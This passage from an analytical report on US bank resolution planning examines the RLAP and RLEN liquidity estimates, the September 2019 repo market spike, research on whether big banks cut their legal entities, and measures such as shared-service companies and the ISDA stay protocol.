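A subsidiary may need cash and capital in advance because the rest of the group may be unable to send them in time during a crisis. Sections 23A and 23B of the Federal Reserve Act limit what an insured bank can lend to its affiliates, and a living will cannot assume that regulators would waive those limits. A foreign supervisor who sees the group in trouble may stop money from leaving the country. Taxes, time zones and settlement systems can also delay a transfer for longer than a subsidiary can wait.

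For RLAP, the agencies also bar a group from assuming that an intermediate holding company will pass money from one subsidiary to another, so the group cannot count on that company to collect the bank's spare $20 billion and pass it on. The group may still assume that money flows from the intermediate company to the subsidiaries.

Loans within the group are harder to handle. In general, the bank must treat an affiliate as a third party and assume that an overnight loan to it comes due the next day. But if the parent has lent money overnight to the broker-dealer, this means assuming that the broker-dealer repays the parent just when it needs the cash most. Banks pointed out that different ways of applying the guidance could produce very different results. The agencies replied that treating affiliates as third parties is acceptable only where it reflects the real obstacles to moving money,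 so a bank cannot use it to count trapped cash as available.

Commenters complained that these assumptions were unrealistic, particularly for groups with support agreements. They have a point, since some of the bank's surplus would probably be usable. But the agencies want foreign supervisors to trust the group, and a supervisor can more easily check a simple assumption that no surplus moves than a model of how much might.

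The ordinary liquidity coverage ratio (LCR) instead requires a bank to have enough high-quality liquid assets to cover its net outflows over 30 days of stress, and it applies mainly to the group as a whole. If the LCR used the same invented outflows, the group's ratio would be 98 percent, and it could comply by adding $3 billion. RLAP would therefore require up to $20 billion more than the LCR. The difference would be smaller if the LCR did not count part of the bank's surplus, as happens when the law prevents a subsidiary from sending the money elsewhere. Regulators also set the LCR's outflow rates, whereas RLAP uses the bank's own.

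### How the estimate becomes a reason to file

RLAP mostly affects how much money a group holds and where, while RLEN affects when its parent files for bankruptcy. Suppose the invented group would need $60 billion in minimum operating liquidity after the parent's filing and another $50 billion for peak outflows, making its RLEN $110 billion. The parent has to file before the group's liquid assets fall below that figure, so the group can spend only $40 billion of its initial $150 billion trying to avoid bankruptcy.

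That money would not last long. If the $153 billion of outflows came evenly over 30 days, the group would lose about $5 billion a day and reach the limit on the eighth day. If the parent had also built up the $23 billion that RLAP calls for, the group would reach it on the thirteenth day. A real run would probably start faster.

The board cannot wait until the last moment, because its lawyers need time to draft the petition and the emergency motions, and the parent needs time to send its final contribution to the subsidiaries. The agencies therefore ask each bank to set a series of triggers, each linked to a specific action, and to write "playbooks" saying who must do what. In the invented group, they might look like this:

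1. At $140 billion, the treasurer starts reporting to senior management every day.
2. At $130 billion, the board meets and the lawyers begin preparing the bankruptcy papers.
3. At $120 billion, the parent makes its final contribution under the support agreement.
4. Before the total reaches $110 billion, the board decides whether to file.

Capital triggers based on RCEN work in the same way, and banks also use market signals. A total for the group may not be enough, since $110 billion is little use if most of it is in the wrong subsidiary. Some banks therefore also need triggers for individual entities. The agencies chose not to require a trigger that they could activate themselves, so the directors still decide whether to file for bankruptcy.

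Directors of a failing company usually have strong reasons to keep going and hope for a buyer, and by the time they give up, the cash has often run out. RLEN gives them a figure, agreed before the crisis, at which to stop looking for a rescue while the group still has a great deal of money.

A commenter warned that rigid estimates might produce "false positives", in which a bank files for bankruptcy when it could have survived. The agencies replied that banks must base their plans on the Federal Reserve's severely adverse stress-test scenario but should be able to substitute actual conditions in a real crisis. This flexibility makes a needless bankruptcy less likely, but it also lets managers who want to avoid filing argue for a lower estimate when their judgment is least reliable.

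### What happened in September 2019

The best evidence that these estimates affect banks' daily business, and not just a hypothetical bankruptcy, comes from a few days in September 2019, when banks had large amounts of cash and did not lend it.

Securities dealers and hedge funds borrow large sums overnight through repurchase agreements, or "repo". On September 16, 2019, companies were paying quarterly taxes and investors were paying for newly issued Treasury bonds, which drew cash out of the banking system. Reserves, the money banks keep in their accounts at the Federal Reserve, fell by $120 billion in two business days. *Recent Money Market Developments*, a Federal Reserve staff memo (Anbil, Anderson and colleagues, 2019), reports that a broad measure of the overnight repo rate jumped from 2.43 percent on Monday to 5.25 percent on Tuesday, and that some borrowers paid as much as 10 percent.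 The Federal Reserve had to supply $53 billion that Tuesday morning, and rates fell immediately.

The staff had expected some pressure, but not this much. Banks still had $1.34 trillion in reserves, well above the $1 trillion or so that the staff thought they wanted. A bank could have earned several times as much, at very little risk, by moving money from its reserves into overnight loans backed by Treasury bonds.

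On an October call with analysts, recorded in *Q3 FY2019 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2019), JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, compared the bank's reserves to a checking account that starts the day at $120 billion, drops to $60 billion as payments go out, and returns to $120 billion by evening. He believed the bank needed this cash for "resolution and recovery and liquidity stress testing" and so could not lend it. He added that many other banks were probably in the same position.

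Less than a year earlier, by contrast, when repo rates rose above 6 percent at the end of 2018, the bank moved more than $100 billion out of its account at the Federal Reserve and into repo, according to American Banker's *JPMorgan felt barred from calming repo market by regulations* (2019). The estimates already existed then, but Dimon said that the bank had more cash than the rules required. This suggests that resolution liquidity works as a floor that makes little difference while reserves are plentiful but can suddenly matter a great deal when they are not.

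Dimon also had something to gain from blaming the rules. In the week of the spike, he and the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, used it to call for looser liquidity requirements, according to *US bankers seize on repo-market stress to push for softer liquidity rules*. Better Markets, which campaigns for tighter financial regulation, complained in its *Repo Markets and Regulations Fact Sheet* (2019) that banks and their allies had blamed the Dodd-Frank rules before anyone clearly knew the cause.

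### Which rule held the banks back

The LCR can hardly be the explanation, because it counts a dollar of reserves, a dollar of Treasury bonds and a dollar lent overnight against Treasury bonds the same. A bank that moved $10 billion from one to another would have had the same ratio as before. Anbil and colleagues conclude that the liquidity and capital regulations did not directly prevent this kind of lending.

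In *The Role of Bank Regulations in Repo Market Disfunction*, State Street's asset management arm, State Street Global Advisors, instead blames two less visible requirements. One is RLAP and RLEN, and the other is the Federal Reserve's confidential review of big banks' liquidity, known as CLAR, which draws on the banks' own stress tests. The firm argues that examiners prefer reserves to Treasury bonds for both purposes, because a bank can make a payment from its reserves instantly but has to sell the bonds first. This fits Dimon's account, but the firm describes its evidence as anecdotal, and its parent is one of the eight banks that have to produce the estimates.

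The published guidance only partly supports the argument. For RLAP, the agencies count overnight loans backed by Treasury bonds as liquid assets of the parent, so in principle that estimate should not have discouraged repo lending much more than the LCR did. RLEN is more likely to have discouraged it, because minimum operating liquidity includes cash for payments during the day, and a bank cannot make those payments with cash it has lent overnight.

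But Dimon told the analysts that the account had to stay above zero even on a day of extreme stress. The resolution guidance is less strict, because it lets a bank assume that its insured subsidiaries can borrow from the Federal Reserve during the day if they have enough capital and post collateral. The zero floor must therefore have come from somewhere else, such as the stress tests, private discussions with examiners or the bank's own caution. Anbil and colleagues found that banks were generally reluctant to use this intraday credit.

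Lending to affiliates is another possible channel. A group's reserves usually sit in its insured bank, while its broker-dealer does most of the repo business with clients. To calm the market, the bank would have had to lend to the broker-dealer, but RLAP makes it hard to rely on transfers between entities. The memo reports that the G-SIBs' banks do not seem to have lent more to their broker-dealers on September 16 and 17, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

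Some of the memo's evidence suggests causes other than regulation. The G-SIBs typically held about $200 billion more in reserves than the lowest level they had told the Federal Reserve they were comfortable with. If that level already included resolution liquidity, the banks as a group had reserves to spare. Earlier in 2019, they had said they would lend nearly $100 billion against Treasury bonds and similar assets at rates 4 to 50 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) above what the Federal Reserve paid them. In September they could have earned far more than that, but they hardly increased their lending. The staff suggest that some banks held back because they did not know how long the spike would last or what their depositors would do. They also think that supervision may have made banks' own risk managers more cautious. On that point they discuss internal stress tests but not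 resolution plans, though the Federal Reserve redacted parts of the memo before releasing it.

Resolution liquidity probably contributed to the banks' inaction, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the stress tests. Dimon named them together. The two overlap by design, since banks use their internal stress assumptions to calculate RLAP.

### What bank treasurers say

The Federal Reserve regularly asks banks for their "lowest comfortable level of reserves", the point at which they would start borrowing or selling assets to get more. In an early survey of 80 banks, a majority ranked routine payments during the day as the first or second most important reason for that level, according to ABA Banking Journal. Meeting internal liquidity stress measures came next. Banks would need cash for routine payments even without living wills. Resolution needs could be part of the stress measures,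 but the survey does not show how large a part.

More recent surveys show that treasurers care about liquidity rules in general. In the Federal Reserve's *Senior Financial Officer Survey* (2026), conducted in March, 92 banks used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate factors that might change how they manage reserves over the next two years. Changes in liquidity regulation came first, with an average of 3.9 overall and 4.1 among domestic banks, while changes in capital regulation averaged 2.6. The survey did not list resolution planning separately, so concerns about RLEN and the LCR would both have counted as concerns about liquidity regulation.

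The same survey is also a small test of State Street Global Advisors' theory about 2019, that capital rules discouraged banks from borrowing money to lend in the repo market. In November 2025 regulators loosened one of these rules, the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio, which limits a G-SIB's total assets relative to its capital, regardless of how safe those assets are. Six of the eight G-SIBs reported that the change had not affected their repo business or would not affect it, and the other two reported an increase. None expected it to change their reserves, though two were unsure. Capital was evidently not the main limit for most of them in 2026, but reserves were also far more plentiful than in 2019. Reserves were about $3 trillion in mid-September 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *September 2025 Senior Financial Officer Survey Results* (2025).

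This evidence doesn't show how much money banks moved into particular subsidiaries because of RLAP. JPMorgan Chase's $120 billion is the total for one account that served several purposes, including everyday payments. The estimates clearly came from resolution planning, since no ordinary liquidity rule makes a bank forecast what each subsidiary would need after the parent's bankruptcy. It is much less certain how much the estimates changed what banks hold.

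### Trapped money and money that never arrives

Even a group with enough liquidity has to decide where to keep it. Suppose the parent of the invented group has raised the $23 billion it needs. It could give $15 billion to the broker-dealer and $8 billion to the foreign subsidiary now, or keep everything and wait to see where it is needed.

Two things could then go wrong. Total outflows could match the forecast but fall more heavily on the broker-dealer than expected, with $53 billion there and only $20 billion at the foreign subsidiary. Or the forecast could be right but the parent's money could fail to arrive, perhaps because a creditor persuades a court to block it or because the directors hesitate.

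| Where the $23 billion is | Outflows shift to the broker-dealer | The parent cannot send money |
|---|---|---|
| All in the subsidiaries | The broker-dealer is $8 billion short, while $8 billion sits unused abroad | Every subsidiary has enough |
| All at the parent | Every subsidiary has enough | The broker-dealer is $15 billion short and the foreign subsidiary $8 billion |

The agencies tell banks not to rely exclusively on either placing resources in subsidiaries in advance or keeping them at the parent. They have declined to set a percentage because the right balance depends on the subsidiary. A large foreign trading business can lose money in ways nobody predicted, and its supervisor may act quickly, whereas a small American bank is easier to forecast and to help.

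Foreign supervisors complicate the choice because their actions depend on how much the local subsidiary already holds. A supervisor can wait while the American parent goes through bankruptcy if the subsidiary has plenty of cash, but has a reason to seize the subsidiary's assets before anyone else does if it depends on a promise of money from the parent. Placing more money abroad therefore makes the strategy more likely to work, up to a point. If every country insists on a large local reserve, the parent has little left to send wherever losses occur. The agencies acknowledge that too much prepositioned capital could be "self-defeating" for this reason.

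The banks asked the agencies to relax the requirements once secured support agreements were in place, arguing that a binding contract would get the money where it was needed. The agencies refused in 2019, calling the agreements an "imperfect substitute" for money already in the subsidiary, partly because no one had tested them and partly because several supervisors might count on the same funds. In the invented group, the broker-dealer's regulator and the foreign supervisor could each conclude that the parent's $23 billion made their own subsidiary safe, so together they would be counting on $46 billion. Cash in the foreign subsidiary's own account avoids this problem but is hard to use anywhere else.

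### Gould's objection, and the case for the estimates

Comptroller Gould wants to put the four estimates on a sounder basis or, preferably, get rid of them. He knows them well, since banks once hired him to check that their models worked. In a January 2026 speech, he called them "highly assumptions-driven" and less rigorous than other financial models (Gould 2026). His complaint that guidance has become binding also applies to the estimates. They appear in no statute or regulation, but banks have written them into their contracts and board procedures, so they could help determine when one of the world's largest banks goes bankrupt.

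In the invented group, the point at which the parent must file depends heavily on the estimate of peak outflows. That estimate makes up $50 billion of the group's $110 billion RLEN. It is a guess about how customers and lenders would behave after an event that has never happened to an American G-SIB, so data from ordinary days cannot confirm it. If the true figure were $70 billion, the parent would have to file after losing $20 billion instead of $40 billion. If it were $30 billion, the parent could lose $60 billion before filing.

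But without the estimate, the board would still have to guess how much cash the subsidiaries needed, and it would do so over a weekend, with less information and a strong wish to believe that the bank could survive. Assumptions written down in advance can at least be challenged by the bank's own reviewers and its regulators. If the extra liquidity is useful, the banks' willingness to change their behavior also counts in favor of the estimates. But that willingness makes Gould's legal complaint more serious, because a requirement that can keep tens of billions of dollars out of the repo market ought to go through the normal rulemaking process.

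Regulators could address that complaint by turning the estimates into a formal rule and publicly explaining the assumptions. They nearly promised something similar in 2019, when they said they intended to publish more on resolution liquidity and internal TLAC and would seek public comment on any new guidance or rules. Gould would prefer that regulators drop the estimates, but he would accept them if they had a sound legal and analytical basis. He also wants regulators to reconsider any triggers and playbooks that depend on them.

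His speech did not change the requirements by itself. *Resolution Planning Faces Regulatory Uncertainty* (2026), a note published early that year by the consultancy Patomak Global Partners, advised banks that they still had to comply until the rules or guidance changed. It added that the Financial Stability Board was moving in the opposite direction and had just made funding in resolution a priority. The FDIC's June 2026 proposal to reduce its planning requirements would not be enough to remove the four estimates, because they come from guidance the FDIC issued jointly with the Federal Reserve.

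## Whether banks cut their number of legal entities, and why

Bankruptcy law deals with each company separately. A bank may treat its trading business as one unit, but the traders might work for a company in London, their trades might be booked at another in New York, and a third might own the computers. If all three fail, each goes through its own proceeding, as Lehman's subsidiaries did in 2008.

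Single point of entry avoids most of these proceedings by keeping the subsidiaries open, but the number and arrangement of entities still matter because the parent's support often has to pass through several companies to reach a subsidiary. *What Can We Learn from Publicly Available Data in Banks’ Living Wills?* (Bright, Glasserman and colleagues, 2016), a brief from the Treasury's Office of Financial Research, found that the average subsidiary of an American G-SIB was about four to six layers of ownership below the parent, and that some were as many as 20 layers down. A subsidiary six layers down has five companies between it and the parent. The directors of each might have to approve a transfer, and any outside creditors of those companies might try to keep the money from going further down.

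### What the criteria ask for

In August 2014 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC told the first group of filers to make their legal structures simpler and more rational. They became more specific in April 2016, when their guidance for the 2017 plans asked each G-SIB to write "legal entity rationalization" criteria. The 2019 guidance kept this request. Under the criteria, a bank should:

- put each activity in an entity where it supports the resolution strategy;
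- keep the lines of ownership and funding between the parent and the material entities clean, with few intermediate holding companies;
- make it possible to sell or wind down particular operations quickly enough to help in a resolution;
- protect the insured bank from the risks of the group's nonbank subsidiaries;
- avoid complexity that could impede a resolution, and keep redundant and dormant entities to a minimum.

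The guidance sets no target for the number of entities. Only the last item is directly about the count, and it mainly concerns companies that do nothing or duplicate others. A bank could satisfy the criteria with 2,000 sensibly arranged entities, or fail them with 200 because a foreign subsidiary owned its American broker-dealer. Banks also have to keep applying the criteria, so a manager who wants to set up a new company should have to explain how it fits the strategy.

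In December 2016, regulators restricted Wells Fargo's ability to add companies because it had not fixed two deficiencies in its resolution plan, one of which was legal entity rationalization.

### The count in 2007 and 2017

Goldberg and Meehl (2020), in *Complexity in Large U.S. Banks*, counted the legal entities in the 50 largest American bank holding companies just before the financial crisis and again ten years later. The figures below come from the published version, since an earlier version has different medians and maxima.

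| The 50 largest bank holding companies | Second quarter of 2007 | Second quarter of 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Average assets ($ billions) | 178 | 252 |
| Average number of legal entities | 232 | 189 |
| Median number of legal entities | 59.5 | 39 |
| Most entities in one company | 2,834 | 1,258 |
| Average number of industries | 13.6 | 11.5 |
| Average number of countries | 7.9 | 7.4 |
| Most countries for one company | 80 | 69 |

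The average number of entities fell by 18 percent while average assets grew by 41 percent. The banks left few industries and even fewer countries, so they were mostly doing the same things through fewer companies.

The two banks with the most entities in 2007 account for all of the net fall of about 2,110 across the 50 banks. They had 2,834 and 1,900 entities that year, and no bank had more than 1,258 in 2017, so together they must have cut at least 2,218. The lower median indicates that the typical bank also had fewer entities, but increases at some of the other banks offset those reductions.

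Most of the net fall was in American entities. The number of foreign entities fell by about 300, from 2,262 to 1,963, so domestic entities account for the other 1,800. Cutting foreign subsidiaries would probably have helped more, because they tend to cause the worst trouble when a bank fails. The banks did cut the number of foreign subsidiaries that were themselves banks by 31%, from 100 to 69.

The comparison leaves out Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and five other firms that regulators began to treat as bank holding companies only after the crisis had started. It also doesn't show changes between 2007 and 2017. JPMorgan Chase bought Bear Stearns in 2008, and Bank of America agreed to buy Merrill Lynch the same year. Each purchase brought in many subsidiaries, so the buyers' entity counts may have risen well above their 2007 levels before they fell. Mergers and failures also changed which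 banks were on the list. For example, Wachovia and National City were among the ten largest in 2007 but had disappeared by 2017.

The banks' later plans give more detail on process than on the number of entities. Bank of America's *2025 Resolution Plan Submission* (2025) still lists legal entity rationalization among the bank's resolution capabilities, but the public summary gives it only about a page. JPMorganChase's 2025 plan also covers it, together with separability. The Federal Reserve (2026) reported that the agencies found no shortcomings in these plans, so the agencies seem fairly satisfied with how the banks manage their structures, but this does not mean the number of entities has kept falling.

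### Comparing banks that filed with banks that did not

A before-and-after count of legal entities cannot show why the number fell. *Bank Complexity, Governance, and Risk* (Correa and Goldberg, 2020) uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change at banks that had to file living wills with the change at banks that did not. Suppose a filing bank goes from 1,000 entities to 700, while a bank that never files goes from 100 to 90, a fall of 10 percent. If the filing bank would also have cut its entities by 10 percent without having to file, it would have been left with 900. The estimated effect of filing is then the further fall from 900 to 700, or about 22 percent.

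Correa and Goldberg studied 47 American bank holding companies with at least $25 billion in assets, including Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, from 2009 to mid-2018. Like Cetorelli and Traina, they used the staggered filing dates for resolution plans, which ran from July 2012 for the largest banks to the end of 2013 for those with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets. They took the logarithm of each bank's entity count, so that a cut from 1,000 to 700 counts the same as one from 100 to 70. They estimated how much a bank's count changed from its usual level once the bank had to file, after allowing for its size, funding and mix of assets, and for the state of the economy.

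The number of legal entities fell by about 15 percent after banks had to start filing resolution plans. The estimated drop is about 29 percent for banks that had more than $750 billion in assets in 2009. For smaller filing banks, it is about 11 percent and only marginally statistically significant.

Correa and Goldberg found no significant change in the range of industries or countries where the banks had subsidiaries. This favors living wills as an explanation, since a bank that was merely retreating from risky business would probably also have left some industries and countries. Banks with more independent directors and institutional shareholders cut legal entities about as much as other banks, so shareholder pressure does not seem to be the reason either.

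The number of entities might also have begun to fall before any bank filed a plan. To check, Correa and Goldberg ran a placebo test using only data from 2009 to 2012, treating the requirement as if it had started when Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010. They found no significant change in the number of entities. If banks had been steadily closing entities since the crisis, the test would probably have detected it.

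### How far the estimate can be trusted

The estimate for the largest banks rests on only about half a dozen American banks, those with more than $750 billion in assets. The additional fall in legal entities at these banks, compared with smaller filers, could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 36 percent. Even this range may be too narrow, because the usual formulas tend to understate uncertainty when a result depends on so few banks.

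Correa and Goldberg's difference-in-differences comparison with banks that did not file is also looser than a standard one, which would remove anything that affected all banks in a given quarter. They instead adjust for GDP growth, the level of credit relative to GDP, and expected stock market volatility. If something else led all banks to close companies after 2012, such as a change in tax law or in accounting costs, their estimate of the effect of living wills would include part of that fall. This problem affects the extra fall at the largest banks less, because a general trend should have reduced every bank's count by a similar percentage.

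Other post-crisis rules could also have affected the results, and Correa and Goldberg acknowledge in their October 2020 revision that isolating the role of living wills is challenging. They report a useful check on 27 banks with $25 billion to $100 billion in assets, of which only those above $50 billion had to file living wills. None was a G-SIB, so neither the G-SIB surcharge nor the TLAC rule applied. The results were broadly similar. But the Federal Reserve's annual stress tests and other Dodd-Frank requirements also started at $50 billion, so the check cannot separate their effects from those of living wills.

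The G-SIB surcharge is a weaker alternative explanation for cuts in legal entities than it might seem. It rises with a bank's "complexity", which regulators measure by derivatives and by assets that are hard to value, as Buch and Goldberg (2021) explain in *Complexity and Riskiness of Banking Organizations*. A bank can reduce its score by shrinking its trading book, but not by merging two subsidiaries. Banks may still restructure to reduce the cost of complying with other rules. Correa and Goldberg cite a 2016 study of the largest global banks by Carmassi and Herring on this point, and a subsidiary that costs more to supervise than it earns is an obvious candidate for closure.

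The crisis mergers may be a more serious rival explanation. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo all took over large firms in 2008, and all were above the $750 billion line. A buyer can need years to absorb the companies it acquires, because it has to move customers, licenses and contracts, and unwind tax arrangements. If this work peaked after 2012, it would look like an effect of living wills at the banks where the estimated effect is largest. The placebo result is some evidence against this, since it shows no such consolidation in the first years after the mergers, but buyers may have left the simplest and least urgent closures until last.

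### What happened to risk

Regulators wanted simpler banks because those banks would be less dangerous to everyone else, so Correa and Goldberg also checked whether risk changed. They measured systemic risk as how much capital a bank would lack after a severe fall in the stock market. After filing began, this predicted shortfall fell by about $21 billion at the largest banks and did not change significantly at the others. Liquidity risk rose on average, as measured by how a bank's share price responds when borrowing between banks becomes more expensive.

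They interpret this as a trade-off. A group with many entities in many places can move cash between them when funding runs short, so simplification may protect the financial system while leaving the bank more exposed to a cash shortage. That would be awkward for regulators, who were asking the same banks to hold more liquidity for a resolution.

The evidence for the trade-off is thin, though. Liquidity risk rose less at the largest banks, which had cut the most entities. In the revised version of the study, banks with a wider geographic spread had lower liquidity risk, but having more entities made no clear difference. Living wills did not change the banks' geographic spread. Correa and Goldberg suggest that capital rules may explain a fall in the risk specific to each bank. Those rules could equally explain much of the fall in systemic risk, because a bank that starts with more capital will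 have a smaller shortfall after a crash, however many subsidiaries it has.

### A study that found no simplification

Bright and colleagues, by contrast, concluded in May 2016 that the eight G-SIBs had reduced neither their complexity nor their interconnectedness. They compared the public sections of the plans the banks had filed in July 2014 and July 2015, and also used the Federal Reserve's public data on corporate structure. The number of critical operations had not changed, the number of core business lines had hardly changed, and four of the eight banks listed the same number of material entities in both years.

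Their figures for the end of October 2015 also show how much the count depends on which banks it includes.

| Bank | Legal entities | Of which "Domestic Entity Other" |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 3,119 | 1,658 |
| Morgan Stanley | 3,047 | 1,976 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 2,543 | 1,776 |
| Bank of America | 1,507 | 1,177 |
| Wells Fargo | 1,301 | 1,090 |
| Citigroup | 1,127 | 458 |
| Bank of New York Mellon | 825 | 429 |
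| State Street | 213 | 60 |
| Total | 13,682 | 8,624 |

Goldberg and Meehl's before-and-after figures leave out Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had 45 percent of the G-SIBs' legal entities.

The brief's conclusion about interconnectedness is less well supported. Bright and colleagues counted the links between material entities, such as shared services and loans, and found 140 operational and 52 financial links at JPMorgan Chase. But the counts come only from the 2015 plans, so they cannot show whether the number of links was falling, and some banks gave too little detail for any count.

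The brief and Correa and Goldberg's study could both be right about complexity, because they cover different periods. The brief's data end about six months before the April 2016 guidance, while Correa and Goldberg's continue until 2018. If the banks had simplified little by late 2015, much of the fall in complexity probably came between then and 2018. This would suggest that the duty to file a plan did little by itself, and that the banks acted once regulators rejected their plans and told them what to change.

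JPMorgan Chase's numbers are consistent with this but hard to interpret. Bright and colleagues counted 2,543 entities there in October 2015, while Goldberg and Meehl found no bank with more than 1,258 in the second quarter of 2017. The gap could easily come from different rules about which partly owned companies to count. If both teams counted the same kinds of companies, JPMorgan Chase closed more than half of its entities in about 20 months, soon after regulators had rejected its plan. That would be striking evidence that the rejection worked, but such a fast cut would be surprising at a bank of that size. The two counts should not be treated as a single series until someone matches the lists company by company.

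Banks outside the United States also cut their affiliates over the past decade, especially in the countries whose banks had the most, while the number of industries those affiliates operated in hardly changed, according to Buch and Goldberg. American living wills cannot explain all of these cuts. Many of those countries were adopting their own resolution rules, so similar pressure from regulators might explain the shared pattern, but so might a general wish to save money after the crisis.

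### What the count includes

About 63 percent of the G-SIBs' 13,682 entities in 2015 were in the catch-all category "Domestic Entity Other", and the Federal Reserve's public data have no information on what those companies did. The same data list only 14 national banks and 39 securities broker-dealers. Almost all the businesses that people worry about in a bank failure are in a small fraction of the companies.

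Many of the remaining entities own housing. American banks invest in affordable housing partly to earn tax credits and to meet their obligations under the Community Reinvestment Act, which encourages banks to serve poorer neighborhoods. They often set up a separate company or partnership for each project, so a bank that backs 300 apartment buildings might have 300 entities for them. In 2017, housing vehicles made up at least 25 percent of nonfinancial subsidiaries at each of the ten largest banks in Goldberg and Meehl's study. The lowest share in 2007 was 10 percent.

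Affordable housing vehicles make little difference when a bank fails. A vehicle that owns an apartment building does not clear payments or trade derivatives, and an administrator can sell the bank's stake in it in due course. If a bank doubled its investment in affordable housing, its entity count might rise sharply, but the bank would be no harder to resolve. A bank could also add housing vehicles while simplifying elsewhere, so the count can understate progress as well as exaggerate it.

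The mix of financial subsidiaries changed too. At the ten largest banks, nonbank lenders and related companies, a group that includes mortgage and consumer finance firms, fell from 36 percent of financial subsidiaries in 2007 to 12 percent in 2017. Companies that manage portfolios rose from 24 to 43 percent. The decline in nonbank lenders seems at least partly a result of the mortgage crisis, since a bank that stops a kind of lending has good reason to close the subsidiaries that did it, whether or not it has to write a living will.

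The number of material entities, a measure that avoids most of this noise, fell only slightly. The eight G-SIBs listed 170 in 2017 and 166 in 2019, according to Risk.net's *‘Living wills’ show some G-Sibs will be simpler to resolve*. Four of the banks shortened their lists, with JPMorgan Chase making the largest cut, to 24.

The short period may explain part of this, since the banks had already rewritten their plans in response to the 2016 guidance and may have done most of the easy work. The measure is also flawed because each bank decides which entities are material. A bank that plans more thoroughly may add a data center company it had overlooked, which would raise its count.

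### What a falling count proves

Suppose the parent in the hypothetical group described earlier owns the London subsidiary through three intermediate companies, and the group also has 200 dormant companies left over from old deals. Closing the dormant companies would save some filing fees and leave an administrator with less to sort through, but it would not get money to London any faster. Removing two of the three intermediate companies would reduce the number of entities by only two, but it would eliminate two boards that might delay the parent's support and two sets of creditors who might claim it.

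Under the criteria, banks are expected to make both changes, but the total count mostly reflects the first. A fall in the total is therefore decent evidence that banks were tidying their structures, but weak evidence that they became easier to resolve. It also suggests that the requirement affected more than the documents, since closing a company takes legal work. But much of that work may have been worth doing anyway, so the closures are a less convincing effect of resolution planning than the support agreements, which banks had little other reason to make.

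The number of legal entities can still matter. Correa and Goldberg cite a 2018 study by Antill and Sarkar, who estimated the implicit government subsidy to big banks from share prices and linked more than half of it since 2007 to organizational complexity. If investors thought that a bank with thousands of entities was too complex to be allowed to fail, then cutting the number might have made them less confident of a rescue, even if many of the closed companies were trivial. But investors might have been reacting to something else that complex banks have in common, such as large trading businesses.

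A better test would follow the criteria more closely by counting the companies between the parent and each material entity, the material entities that mix businesses a buyer would want separately, and the links between parts of the group that would survive and parts that would be sold. Bright and colleagues tried to count such links in the 2015 plans. They found 32 operational links at Bank of America, 34 at Goldman Sachs and only 4 at Wells Fargo, but several other banks had not published enough detail. To judge whether the banks had become easier to take apart, repeating this count for the 2025 plans would be more useful than totalling their subsidiaries again.

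## Businesses and services made easier to separate

A group with few subsidiaries can still be hard to take apart if those subsidiaries cannot operate without one another. Suppose the broker-dealer in the hypothetical group described earlier owns the computers that process the bank's payments. If a buyer takes over the broker-dealer, the bank could lose its payment system even if it has plenty of capital and cash. Since 2012 the large banks have reorganized the services their subsidiaries share, rewritten contracts with outsiders, prepared some businesses for sale and built models for unwinding their derivatives.

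### Shared services

One solution is to move the computers and the staff who run them into a separate service company. This company takes no deposits and does no trading, so market losses are unlikely to make it fail. It charges the other subsidiaries fees and keeps enough cash to pay its staff if a subsidiary pays late. If someone buys the broker-dealer, the service company can keep serving it until the buyer moves it to other systems. Alternatively, the broker-dealer could keep the computers and sign a contract to keep processing the bank's payments at a set price, whatever happens to the rest of the group.

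A consultancy's review of the G-SIBs' 2017 resolution plans, published on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, found that some had restructured significantly to put shared services in their main bank or in dedicated service companies. They had also written or improved contracts between affiliates, and most had built systems to track who provided what to whom.

This work sometimes added companies. According to the review, the eight banks listed 170 material entities in 2017, up from 119 in their first plans. Bank of America's count rose from 7 to 17, and only Goldman Sachs listed fewer than in its first plan. The review attributes the increase partly to new service companies and partly to better analysis of how each bank's subsidiaries depended on one another.

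Regulators pressed banks hard to make these changes. In December 2016 they restricted Wells Fargo's growth after it failed to fix two deficiencies, one of which concerned shared services, according to *Resolution Plans and Resolution Strategies*, an academic study of the G-SIBs' plans. They also threatened to cap its nonbank and broker-dealer assets at their September 2016 level. Banks had other reasons to make the changes too, since centralizing technology can save money and British supervisors have their own continuity requirements.

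American Express' *2025 Resolution Plan* (2025) shows how much can depend on contracts between affiliates. The company is not a G-SIB, but it is large enough to file. Its Indian subsidiary handles data processing, accounting and customer service. The Singapore branch of an Irish subsidiary owns its credit-risk and fraud models, and another subsidiary owns its trademarks. American Express assumes that these three subsidiaries would stay out of insolvency proceedings. But its main operating company, which runs the card network and employs key staff, would be in bankruptcy while the FDIC ran the bank that issues most of its American consumer cards. The FDIC would therefore depend on that bankrupt company to keep the cards working.

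American Express has added language to the contracts between its affiliates to keep services going in both proceedings. That may not be enough, because a bankrupt company can usually ask the judge to release it from a contract it no longer wants. American Express argues that the FDIC and the bankrupt companies would have reason to cooperate because the business is worth much more intact. This is plausible as long as they expect to sell everything to the same buyer. If the sale fell through, each would have more reason to look after its own creditors.

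### Contracts with outsiders

Banks also depend on outside suppliers, such as software companies, which might cancel their contracts when the parent files for bankruptcy. The G-SIBs reported in 2017 that they were adding resolution-friendly terms to their supplier contracts. Such terms generally require the supplier to continue as long as someone pays it.

Derivatives contracts are more dangerous because thousands of clients might terminate them on the same day if the parent that guaranteed them went bankrupt. In their August 2014 feedback on the first group's plans, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC asked the banks to amend these contracts.

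Amending the contracts one at a time would have taken years. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body, instead published a "stay protocol" that November. A firm that signs the protocol changes its contracts with every other signatory at once. ISDA published a broader version a year later.

Suppose the London subsidiary in the hypothetical group has a derivative contract with a hedge fund, the parent guarantees it, and the parent files for bankruptcy on a Friday evening. Without the protocol, the fund could terminate the contract immediately and sell its collateral. Under the protocol, it must wait until Monday at 5 p.m., which is when JPMorganChase's plan would need the judge's ruling on such guarantees. If the judge has let a new holding company take over the guarantee by then, the fund can no longer use the parent's bankruptcy as grounds to terminate.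 It can terminate if the judge has not protected the guarantee, or if the London subsidiary itself misses a payment.

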